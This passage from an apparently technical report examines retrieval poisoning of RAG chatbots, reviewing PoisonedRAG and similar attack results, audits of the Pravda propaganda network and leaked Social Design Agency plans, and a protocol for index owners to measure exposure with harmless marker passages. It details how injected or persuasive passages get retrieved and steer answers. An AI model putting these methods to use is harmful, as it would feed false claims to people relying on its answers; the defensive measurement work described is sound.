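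These rates are still far above what loosely relevant text would achieve, since every passage answers one particular question.

Zou and colleagues also varied the number of injected passages. With k set to five, the attack success rate rose as they went from one injected passage to five, then levelled off. Fitted passages nearly always score high enough to enter the top-k, so once five were injected, further ones could only replace them. Loosely relevant passages seldom score that high, so an attacker who relies on them keeps gaining from adding passages well beyond k.

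Raising k above five had the opposite effect, with the share of questions given the attacker's answer falling slowly as clean passages filled the additional places. At k = 50, injected passages made up about a tenth of what the model received, yet 41% of the HotpotQA questions still got the attacker's answer.

### When a retrieved passage changes the answer

A passage can reach the model without changing its answer. Zou and colleagues injected copies of the question without an answer. On Natural Questions, these filled all five places in the search results, but only 3% of the model's answers matched the attacker's. Passages made with the 2023 optimisation method took 99% of the places but produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time, because they were strings of unconnected words. The exposures of 80% or 90% in the first table would therefore have damaged the search results without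 planting a particular false claim.

Passages that do make a claim compete with the clean evidence the system retrieves. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks like *PoisonedRAG* work only when the injected passages outnumber the clean ones that contain the correct answer. If that were true, poisoning by volume would be much less dangerous, because loosely relevant passages tend to reach the top-k one at a time.

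Their own comparison suggests that the requirement is easy to meet or not strict. They limited *PoisonedRAG* to one injected passage per question, with five passages retrieved, and tested four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In nearly every case, four of the five retrieved passages were clean. The attacker's answer still appeared for 52% to 69% of the targeted questions on Natural Questions, 60% to 83% on HotpotQA and 55% to 69% on MS MARCO.

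Most of those clean passages probably didn't contain the answer. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model check the top five passages for 50 questions from Natural Questions, most questions had fewer than three relevant passages. The useful comparison is therefore between the number of injected passages and the number of clean passages that answer the question, which can be one or even none. In the ferry index, only the winter timetable gives the time of the last winter departure, so one false notice is enough to equal the number of clean passages that answer that question.

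A single passage can succeed even more often if it is written to persuade the model. Zhang and colleagues designed passages to be more persuasive than the correct evidence instead of outnumbering it, and one per question achieved success rates of 84% to 98% across the three question sets. The rates stayed about the same as they raised k from 5 to 30. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise report that one passage per question succeeded against six language models, including on questions that require combining several facts.

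More correct evidence helps against the plainer kind of passage. When Zhang and colleagues supplied extra correct information on Natural Questions, the success rate of a single *PoisonedRAG* passage fell from 69% to 14%, while the rate for their own passages fell from about 96% to about 80%. Ordinary false pages written in bulk are more like the *PoisonedRAG* passages than like Zhang and colleagues' passages.

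These percentages also depend on the scoring rule. Zou and colleagues scored responses both by string matching and by reading them. On Natural Questions, the two counts differed by no more than five percentage points in the main version. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) used a stricter test, in which GPT-4 judged whether the response endorsed the false answer. Under that test, one *PoisonedRAG* passage per question succeeded for 48.2% of questions.

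Qian's own attack optimises a passage for each question while keeping the passage fluent. On a subset of Natural Questions, the passage entered the top ten for 84.6% of questions and changed the answer for 57.5%, or about two-thirds of those where it entered the top ten. The ratio was almost the same on MS MARCO.

Attack success also depends on what the system does after retrieval. Zou and colleagues tested Self-RAG and CRAG, more elaborate designs that judge the usefulness of retrieved passages before answering. The share of injected passages that reached the top five on Natural Questions stayed at 96%, but the attack success rate fell from 97% to 77% and 78%. When a language model agent ran its own searches in several steps, the success rate was 72% on Natural Questions and 52% on MS MARCO.

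An estimate of wrong answers can combine these results with the odds of retrieval. If P(j) is the chance that exactly j injected passages reach the top-k, and a(j) is the chance that the model then gives the attacker's answer, the attack success rate is

P(1) × a(1) + P(2) × a(2) + … + P(k) × a(k).

Zou and colleagues found that a(j) increases with j and is very high once four of the five passages are injected. For poisoning by volume, a(1) is usually the most important term. The middle estimate of exposure for the ferry website was 48%. If a(1) is between 52% and 69%, as it was for a single *PoisonedRAG* passage on Natural Questions, 25% to 33% of the questions would receive the false time. This calculation ignores cases where more than one injected passage is retrieved.

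That range assumes the retrieved passage answers the resident's question. A passage that only mentions winter crossings might reach the top-k without changing the answer. The range also comes from models released between 2022 and 2024, so an operator should measure a(1) again with the model in use. The retrieval figures don't depend on the model that writes the answer.

Near-duplicates can fill most of the top-k, and a(j) is highest when they do. An attacker who copies one page many times will therefore reach fewer questions but mislead a larger share of those reached.

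### Larger collections

If clean passages on other subjects hardly affect the entry threshold, a larger collection should protect only a little, and Qian's results agree. Both tests used roughly one injected passage for each of the 3,452 test questions. Exposure in the top ten was 84.6% in an index of 361,000 passages and 74.2% in a test built from a Wikipedia collection of 21 million. Exposure fell by only about ten percentage points even though the poison fraction was 58 times smaller.

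Qian built the 21-million test from a sample and presents the result as valid for that setup, so it may not match a full index exactly. The passages were also fitted to their questions, and the same rise in the threshold would reduce the retrieval odds of weaker passages by a larger proportion. If scores follow a normal distribution, a drop from 84.6% to 74.2% corresponds to a threshold 0.37 standard deviations higher. For passages whose mean score is three standard deviations below the threshold, that rise would cut p from 0.13% to 0.04%, and the attacker would need about 3.6 times as many passages to keep the same exposure.

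Zou and colleagues found an even smaller effect. They split a 2018 snapshot of English Wikipedia into 21 million passages and repeated their attack on the same questions. For Natural Questions, 95% of the injected passages reached the top five, compared with 96% in the original collection of 2.7 million. For the MS MARCO questions, the share rose from 89% to 95%, even though the Wikipedia collection was more than twice the size of the original. MS MARCO's own passages come from web pages found with Bing and probably answer its questions better than Wikipedia does.

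A collection's subject can matter more than its size. Zhong and colleagues inserted 50 passages optimised for Contriever on Natural Questions into other collections. Exposure was 100% in HotpotQA, which has 5.2 million passages, and 69.6% in ArguAna, a collection of arguments with fewer than 9,000 passages. HotpotQA's questions resemble the ones used for the optimisation, while ArguAna's queries are arguments.

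### Changing the poison fraction

*RAGuard* reports an experiment with much higher poison fractions, from 5% to 30%. The experiment started with 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, each with a question and the passage that answers it. A language model rewrote up to 300 of those passages to include invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning.

With BM25 and no defence, no answers matched the attacker's at fractions of 5% to 20%, and 1.1% matched at 30%. With an embedding model trained to rank such rewrites lower, the attack success rate was 7.2% at a fraction of 10%. *PoisonedRAG* reached a 97% attack success rate on the full Natural Questions collection with at most 500 injected passages, less than 0.02% of the index.

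The poison fraction is again a weak guide to risk, although the two experiments differ in almost every respect. In the *RAGuard* experiment, a higher fraction increased the number of examples with a poisoned rewrite but not the number of injected passages competing for the same question. To measure the effect of volume, an assessor has to hold the questions fixed and increase the number of injected passages on their topic.

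*RAGuard* attributes the BM25 result to the rewrites keeping the original keywords, which gives them no advantage in a keyword search. But an outsider's page about the last ferry might use the residents' words more often than the official timetable does, and BM25 would then rank it higher.

### Large numbers of ordinary passages

None of these experiments added thousands of unoptimised passages on one topic and measured how many questions they were retrieved for. The closest evidence comes from injected passages that were retrieved for questions they were not written for.

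Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that their attack had not targeted. In the version that doesn't require access to the retriever, injected passages influenced the retrieved results for 0.3% of these questions and changed none of the answers. Each trial covered ten target questions, so the index presumably held 50 injected passages, five for each. If so, the average chance p of retrieving a given injected passage for a given question was between 0.006%, if only one appeared each time, and 0.03%, if they filled all five places. This estimate is rough because 0.3% of 1,000 is only three questions.

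At p = 0.006%, an attacker would need nearly 12,000 passages for an even chance of having one retrieved for a given question. But these passages were about unrelated subjects, and an attacker targeting a particular topic would do better. In the shared SciFact test by Sung and colleagues, where every passage concerned the same broad field, p was at least 0.09% for the top ten results.

Passages that answer the question without repeating it had an average p of at least 36%. For a page about winter crossings written by someone who doesn't know the residents' exact questions, p is probably between 0.09% and 36%, a 400-fold range. The formula gives an even chance of exposure with about 700 passages if p is 0.1%, and with seven if p is 10%.

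## What the Pravda network shows about flooding the web

Since April 2022, the pro-Russian Pravda network has posted far more ordinary articles on the open web than any of these experiments injected into an index. Outsiders can't inspect the search indexes that chatbots use, so they can only ask the chatbots questions and record the claims and cited pages in the answers.

### Size and sources of the network

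NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, gives the most detailed description of the network in its audit *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It counted 150 websites in dozens of languages, aimed at 49 countries. About 40 publish in Russian under the names of Ukrainian cities and regions, about 70 target Europe, and about 30 target countries elsewhere. The rest cover themes such as NATO or Donald Trump. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* gives a higher count of 182 domains and subdomains, and NL Times' *Russian disinformation network infects AI chatbots, Dutch investigation finds* gives more than 400 websites. According to the French agency Viginum, which first identified the network, a web company called TigerWeb runs it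 from Russian-occupied Crimea.

NewsGuard's widely quoted figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024 is an estimate of yearly output, not a count. It comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. Its researchers sampled the sites and found an average of 20,273 new articles every 48 hours, or about 3.7 million a year. They consider their estimate low because the sample left out some of the most active sites.

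The number of different texts is much smaller. According to NewsGuard, the sites republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials, often repeating the same claim in several articles and languages. An analysis by the German public broadcaster NDR, reported by the Czech news site Centrum.cz, found that 80% of the sources for the network's German site were Telegram channels. The German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but it averaged only about 100 a day in June 2026. In an index, many of these articles would behave as near-duplicates, and any single topic would make up a small part of the total.

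Crawlers also miss much of the network's content. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, while the site's own list of pages grew much faster. A site's design can also keep its text out altogether. Many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run. DFRLab checked several archived copies and found no article text in any.

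### Whether the articles are meant for machines

The American Sunlight Project concludes that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content. NewsGuard calls this purpose confirmed. Both note that hardly anyone reads the sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. DFRLab adds that the English site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes bulk copying easy.

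NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." The speech shows that at least one propagandist had this idea, but it doesn't establish why TigerWeb built the sites.

Most of this evidence has other explanations. The network started seven months before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots can't have been its original target. Page directories and search optimisation are standard practice for sites seeking human visitors, and a cheap automated site can have a tiny audience because it failed to attract a larger one. Some people do use the articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia contributors who cited them as sources.

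The network's purpose may have changed after 2022, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell. This matters little to an assessor, because a retriever scores an article the same way whatever its publisher intended.

### What the chatbot audits measured

NewsGuard's audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put the figure at 5% for four chatbots. NDR's 2026 test recorded only citations of the network. A fourth audit, by the British think tank Demos, studied a different outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, summarises it in *AI Manipulation*. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, according to Nilsson-Julien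 (2026) in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*.

| Audit | Who chose the questions | Chatbots and answers | Web search | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | NewsGuard: 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 10 chatbots, 450 answers | Setting not stated, but 8 chatbots cite sources | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% |
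| | | | | Linking to the network | 12.4% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 5 questions from NewsGuard, 8 by the researchers | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Left to each chatbot | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| | | | | Linking to the network | 8% |
| NDR, 2026, as reported by Centrum.cz | NDR: 30 queries | Not stated | Not stated | Citing the network | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| Demos, July 2026, as reported by Miller | Demos: 50 claims by another outlet | 5 models, 3,000 answers | Setting not stated, but the study concerns live web search | Supporting or amplifying the claim | 16.6% |

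Across the three audits of the Pravda network, how often chatbots linked to it varied much less than how often they repeated a false claim. The linking rates were 12.4%, 8% and 6.7%, but the samples are too small to rank them. If NDR's 30 queries were a random sample, the true rate behind its 6.7% could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

The gap between 33% and 5% is probably due in large part to how the researchers phrased their questions. NewsGuard asked the chatbots about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and in a form meant to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around safeguards. The 33% figure combines all three. For example, NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" He had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested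 a yes or no, followed by an explanation and sources. No chatbot cited the network in reply.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined citations of Russian state media in four chatbots and found that slanted questions had a similar effect. The chatbots were more likely to cite these sources when a question was biased in Russia's favour.

Scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful, while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, so others cannot repeat its audit exactly.

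A repeated claim doesn't prove that the chatbot retrieved one of the network's pages. In NewsGuard's audit, about 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to the network, and some of those rejected the claim. At least 95 answers repeated a claim without linking to the network. Some of these could have come from the two chatbots that never cite sources. Other answers may have drawn on the Russian outlets that the network copies. Alyukov and colleagues found clearer evidence of this gap. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim in their study, yet it never cited the network.

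Chatbots can also cite the network without endorsing its claims. Of the 34 answers in that study that cited the network, only four (about 12%) used the citation to support the false claim. In the laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues, a single injected passage produced the attacker's answer more than half the time. The rate may have been lower for the chatbots because they had better evidence alongside the propaganda or had learned to reject such claims. But ten of the other 30 answers presented the network's pages as one side of "conflicting reports", which could still mislead a reader.

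The Demos figures describe what chatbots answered and don't measure what they retrieved. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that another 31% of answers used the foundation's claims without naming the source, and 52% rebutted them. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* objects that chatbots often play along with leading questions about invented stories, and that the results don't show that Russia planted the pages to influence chatbots. Because all 50 claims came from ten articles, the study also can't show whether publishing more pages would have increased the effect.

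More recent tests suggest that chatbots have improved, although the questions were different from those in earlier tests. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers asked chatbots 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did well, but the AI summaries above some search results warranted more caution.

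Some alarming percentages come from very broad definitions of propaganda. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of responses, but counted Al Jazeera and the Turkish news agency Anadolu as propaganda sources.

### Volume or gaps in coverage

NewsGuard attributes the citations to the volume of articles and the network's search optimisation. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, topics with little reliable coverage. In the notation for exposure, a larger volume raises m, while a data void raises p by lowering the entry threshold.

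The next table uses the earlier model, in which clean and injected passages are equally relevant, to compare the two predictions. It gives the exposure for one question when the system retrieves five passages.

| Injected passages on the topic | 10 clean passages | 2,000 clean passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 98% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 87% |

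On a poorly covered topic, one injected passage has about a 45% chance of being retrieved, and a hundred passages do little better than ten. On a well-covered topic, a handful of passages is almost harmless, and it takes about 250 to reach the same 45%. The right-hand column should stay near zero however many articles the network publishes if only gaps in coverage matter, but should rise if volume matters.

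Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots three kinds of questions. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three concerned well-known claims that major media had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five matched very specific stories that the researchers had found only on the Pravda network. They asked each chatbot every question eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern.

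| Type of question | Answers | Citing the network | Copilot's answers | Copilot's citing the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 96 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 | 40 | 8 |
| Specific stories | 160 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Chatbots cite the Pravda network more often on topics that other media cover less, as Alyukov and colleagues expected. They argue that successful flooding would have produced citations for all kinds of questions. They would also expect a campaign aimed at gaps in coverage to concentrate on obscure stories, but the network copies pro-Kremlin material regardless of what other media cover.

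Two pairs of questions support their view. Copilot cited the network in 12 of 16 answers about alleged American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, but in none of 16 about such laboratories in Ukraine. The claims are nearly the same, and the network probably has far more pages about Ukraine. If volume were decisive, the answers about Ukraine should have cited the network more often. Major media have debunked the Ukrainian story many times, so a search engine has good pages to choose from.

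The case against volume is much weaker. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations and Grok the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. Copilot's results also barely varied within each question. It cited the network in all eight answers to three questions, in four of eight to a fourth, and in none to the other nine. The study is therefore closer to 13 observations of Copilot than to 416 independent ones, and only three of the 13 concern well-known claims. Even if the network could reach 22% of questions about well-known claims, as in the table's example with 100 injected passages, there would be about a 47% chance that it reached none of these three.

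A volume effect would also produce most citations on poorly covered topics, because p is highest there, so the observed pattern fits both explanations. The two can also work together. Lawfare argues that propagandists exploit gaps by repeating a story until it saturates fringe outlets. A network that copies everything will also have pages on many obscure subjects before anyone asks about them, so its operators don't need to know where the gaps are. Publishing more articles increases the number of gaps the network can fill, even if the hundredth article on the same subject adds nothing.

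Gaps in reliable coverage can also close. Riddle, comparing the two audits, suggests that false stories do well on obscure topics at least until they attract attention. When UTS (2025) retried two of NewsGuard's questions in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both claims and linked to fact-checkers. New reliable pages could explain this, but so could changes to the chatbots.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to count the network's pages and the reliable pages that a search engine holds for each question, then compare questions with the same amount of reliable coverage but different numbers of network pages. None of these audits reports such counts. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary and asked all their questions in English. Reliable coverage of the same events may be thinner in smaller languages, and the Dutch investigation reported by NL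 Times found chatbots repeating the network's claims in Dutch.

### The Social Design Agency's plans

Leaked files from the Social Design Agency describe a second attempt to flood the web. The US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned the Moscow company for spreading disinformation on the Kremlin's behalf. Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 of the files for Bloomberg in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*. The files describe plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and false think tanks, partly to influence chatbots.

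Baker and Bengani report that, according to a planning document dated January 15, 2026, a project aimed at Germany had created 200,000 web pages. The document sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and "training" six AI platforms, but doesn't name the websites. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026), a radio report based on the German outlet t-online, says that more than 200,000 pages existed and that the agency planned to add 500 a month. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* gives the same number as the project's intended size, says the websites were still in preparation, and describes the 500 a month as articles that staff would edit by hand.

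The files are probably genuine. Most carry no company logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that the files' content and style match earlier leaks. Baker and Bengani also used old internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots had existed.

They also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, with pages copied from Russian-language articles. The sites resemble a proposal in the leak, though they were registered in January, about three months before the proposal. The hosting provider suspended all three on June 9. None of these reports identifies the 200,000 German pages or shows a chatbot citing one. A contractor also has reason to exaggerate its progress to the officials who pay it.

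Even if all 200,000 pages exist, most may be harmless. The Armenian sites consisted of copied Wikipedia pages, and the German project may work the same way. If so, only the edited pages contain false claims. At 500 edits a month, the agency would alter 6,000 pages in a year, or 3% of the total, and at 100 a month it would alter 0.6%. The unaltered copies would compete with the false pages in a search, since they contain the same information as the original articles. They would mainly serve to make the site look like a real encyclopedia.

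Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia seldom last because they lack the editors to stay current. He doubts that readers would adopt such a site, but a crawler might still collect it.

### Web search and a plain embedding index

The appearance of a real encyclopedia matters because web search engines rank pages partly by how many other sites link to them, the reputation of their site and how recently someone updated them. A plain embedding index uses only the text. If the harbour town had indexed the whole web that way, a false departure time would score the same on an unknown site as on the ferry company's own, if the wording was identical.

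Site reputation makes the pages of one site succeed or fail together, much like passages from one template. If a domain has a poor reputation with a search engine, its ten-thousandth page has hardly more chance of being retrieved than its first. Differences in how search engines rate the network's domains could explain why Copilot cited them regularly and ChatGPT never did, though no one outside the companies can check this.

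Links and freshness can help an attacker. The Wikipedia citations that DFRLab found send readers to the network and may improve its search ranking. According to Viginum, the network also uses search optimisation. Miller counts more than 50 companies that sell businesses similar help with AI answers. A preference for recent pages helps a network that posts about 10,000 articles a day, especially in the first hours after an event, when few reliable reports exist.

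A chatbot may also answer without searching, and its operator can block a domain before the model reads anything from it. The citation rates of 7% to 12% come from systems with these protections, and from questions researchers chose because the network had covered them or might have, so the rates don't carry over to a private index. If a private index held the same articles and ranked them only by similarity, it would probably retrieve them more often for the same questions. An index that never ingests news sites would retrieve none of them.

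## Measuring the exposure of an index

The chatbot auditors had to work from outside, but the owner of an index can copy it, add passages to the copy and see which ones rank high enough to reach the language model. Counting those passages gives a measured value for p, which for a page about winter crossings could otherwise lie anywhere between 0.09% and 36%. Sung and colleagues have published the closest protocol, but nearly all their test passages contain words taken from the question. A test of poisoning by volume needs markers, which are harmless passages on the topic written by people who haven't seen the test questions.

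### Running the test

The copy should use the same splitter, embedding model, search settings and reranker as the live system, and no resident should be able to reach it.

1. Define the topic by the answers that would do harm if they were wrong. The harbour town might choose every question that the winter ferry timetable answers.
2. Draw at least 50 questions at random from the search log, so that common questions carry more weight. Add a few paraphrases of each, and keep all of them from the people who write the markers.
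3. Ask each question on the clean copy and record the entry threshold. Read the retrieved passages too, because an outsider's text may already be among them.
4. Prepare a pool of M markers for each of several levels of relevance, from the same general field to the exact topic.
5. Score every marker against every question, and count how many beat the threshold. Call this number h.
6. Use h to calculate the exposure for any volume m up to M.
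7. Insert a random m of the markers into the copy, ask all the questions through the full system, and count how many bring a marker to the model. The result should be close to the calculated one.

A marker doesn't need to contain false claims, since a retriever scores relevance, not truth. Its label belongs in a separate field, because a code in the text would change the embedding. Markers are best written as whole pages and run through the real splitter, which produces the kind of passages an outsider would add.

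Pereira and colleagues also record a score margin, the difference between the best poisoned passage and the best clean one. The margin between the best marker and the threshold is more useful for measuring exposure. If the best of 1,000 markers scores just below the threshold, a slightly larger pool might contain one that passes it, while a wide gap suggests that markers of this kind can't be retrieved for the question.

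With a plain embedding index, the owner can do step 5 by comparing each marker's score with the threshold, without inserting anything, because the score doesn't depend on what else the index holds. This doesn't work for hybrid rankings and rerankers, where a passage's final place depends on its rank in earlier stages. For these, the owner has to run each marker through the full system separately, with only the clean passages as competitors. If the owner inserted the whole pool at once, markers would push each other out of the reranker's list of candidates, and h would be too low.

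### From hits to exposure

If h of the M markers beat the threshold for a question, a random m of them include at least one hit with probability

1 − C(M − h, m) / C(M, m),

where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m markers from M. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no hit. With M = 1,000, h = 5 and m = 100, the result is 41%.

The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), where it estimates the chance that at least one of several programs written by a model passes its tests. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated this chance for samples of up to 100 programs.

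Chen and colleagues show that estimating p as h/M and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^m consistently underestimates the probability of at least one hit. In the example, this shortcut gives 39%, which is slightly too low. The gap widens when hits are rare and m is a large part of the pool. With one hit in 1,000 and m = 500, the shortcut gives 39% and the correct answer is 50%. The subsampling formula is unbiased when the markers are independent, because any particular m of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^m and the formula averages over every possible choice of m markers.

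The factorials behind C(M, m) are too large for most software. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, includes code for an equivalent product with one factor per hit:

1 − (1 − m/(M − h + 1)) × … × (1 − m/M).

When fewer than m markers miss, the answer is simply 1. For the example, the factors are 896/996, 897/997, 898/998, 899/999 and 900/1,000.

The last step is to average these results over the questions. Averaging p first can rank two topics in the wrong order. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two invented sets of three problems. The success rates for a single attempt are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first set, an average of 53%, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second, an average of 13%. If these rates were values of p for two topics, 20 passages would give the first topic an exposure of 67% and the second 84%.

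The formula can't go beyond the pool, and near m = M it reports little more than whether the pool contained a hit. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists a pool that is reasonably large relative to m among the formula's assumptions, along with independent draws. For larger volumes, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that p varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best explain the observed counts of hits. The exposure is then

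1 − B(α, β + m) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. In their tests this tracked the true results far better than extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot. It is still an extrapolation, and the outcome at large m depends almost entirely on questions with a very small p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that a test can't resolve rates below one divided by the number of samples. A pool of 1,000 can't distinguish a p of 0.01% from zero.

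### How certain the result is

The test covers only a sample of the questions that residents might ask. An evaluator can estimate how much the average exposure depends on the choice of questions by drawing 60 questions at random from the 60 tested, allowing repeats, and recalculating the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form an interval. Sung and colleagues also resample by question.

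Paraphrases have to stay with their question in every draw, because they tend to succeed or fail together. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) measured how much such groups change the standard error in tests of language models. On a test of 250 mathematics problems, each given in ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large when he treated the translations of a problem as a group. On a reading test with many questions per text, it was about three times as large.

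Kish's formula, which *GYROval* (2026) cites, estimates the number of independent results by dividing the total number of wordings by 1 + ρ × (w − 1), where w is the number of wordings per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With 60 questions in four wordings each and ρ = 0.7, the 240 results are equivalent to 240 / 3.1, or about 77 independent ones. The minimum in step 2 also comes from *GYROval*, which gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for grouping.

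Even so, intervals from small samples tend to be too narrow. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the textbook 95% interval based on a normal curve contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Intervals from resampling also fell short of 95%. When no question is hit, both methods give an interval of zero width. For yes-or-no results, such as those from the full run in step 7, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which the free SciPy software calculates. If markers reach 18 of 60 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 20% to 43%.

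Resampling the questions doesn't show how the result would change with other markers, since every question is tested against the same pool. An owner can check this by having several people or language models write separate batches of markers and comparing the exposure measured with each.

A question without any hits needs particular care. If none of n independent markers beats the threshold, the 95% upper bound on p is

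1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient has a given side effect. For n above 30, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Zero hits in 1,000 trials therefore still allow a p of 0.003, and at that rate 1,000 injected passages have an exposure of 95%. This exposure matches the 95% confidence level because the bound is the value of p at which 1,000 markers would all miss 5% of the time. For 100 injected passages, the same result allows an exposure of 26%. To show that 100 passages have an exposure of no more than 10% for a question, the owner would need about 2,850 markers without a hit.

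The evidence is stronger if the whole pool misses every question. With 60 independent questions, the same formula gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the share of similar questions that this pool would reach. A pool written by other people might reach a larger share.

A result of zero can also mean that the test doesn't work. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the search for side effects was before believing that there were none. To check for this, an owner can add a few control markers that each contain a full test question, and leave them out of the count. Such passages were retrieved every time in the SciFact experiments, so if the controls rarely appear, the setup is probably broken.

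### Errors in the measurement

| Error | Effect on measured exposure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Markers copy the test questions | Much too high | A handful of markers reaches most questions, but far fewer questions that the writers never saw |
| Near-duplicates counted as independent | Usually too high for an attacker with few templates | Hits for a question come in blocks from one template or page |
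| BM25 statistics shift as passages are added | Too high or too low | Clean passages change their scores after the markers go in |
| Approximate search | Too high or too low | An exact search finds other clean passages, or markers that the normal search missed |
| Reranker left out | Usually too high for loosely relevant markers | Markers count as hits but don't reach the model in the full run |

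Near-duplicates can cause the largest error. Suppose the pool has 1,000 markers, 50 from each of 20 templates, and only the 50 from one template beat the threshold. A random 100 of the 1,000 almost certainly include at least one of those 50, so the formula gives more than 99%. But an attacker who writes 100 passages from two of the templates has only a 10% chance of using the successful one. As *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* explains for a similar case, the formula still describes random choices from the existing pool, but it may be biased for the process that produced the pool. Counting templates instead of passages corrects the error. With 20 templates, one successful and two chosen, the formula gives 10%.

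The rule of three has the same weakness. If none of those 1,000 markers were retrieved, and the 50 from each template always shared the same outcome, the owner would have only 20 independent trials. The upper bound on p would be 14%.

The shift in BM25 can be large on a narrow topic. A common version of the word weight is ln(1 + (N − d + 0.5) / (d + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages and d is the number containing the word. In an index of 10,000 passages, 200 of which contain "ferry", the word's weight is 3.9. It falls to 2.2 after the owner adds 1,000 markers that all contain the word. A real attack would also shift the weights, but the amount would depend on m rather than the size of the test pool. The owner should therefore freeze the statistics when counting hits, as Sung and colleagues did, and recalculate them in the full run with m markers.

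If the index uses approximate search, the owner can also run the same 60 questions through an exact search of the copy, which is slow but feasible for that many questions. If the results differ, the threshold from the normal search is the relevant one, because residents use that search.

### A specimen result

The figures in this example are invented. The town tests 60 questions about winter departures with three pools of 2,000 markers, each marker from a separate page. The harbour pool covers the harbour but not the ferry. The crossings pool covers winter crossings, and its writers saw no questions from residents. The informed pool also covers winter crossings, but its writers first read 20 real questions that are not in the test. At 1.7 cents a page, the 6,000 pages cost about $100.

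The counts for the crossings pool follow. The volumes are low, middle and high estimates of how many passages about departure times an outsider's website could add.

| Hits among 2,000 markers | Questions | Exposure at m = 12 | m = 646 | m = 1,624 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 15 | 0.6% | 32% | 81% |
| 4 | 9 | 2.4% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 40 | 6 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
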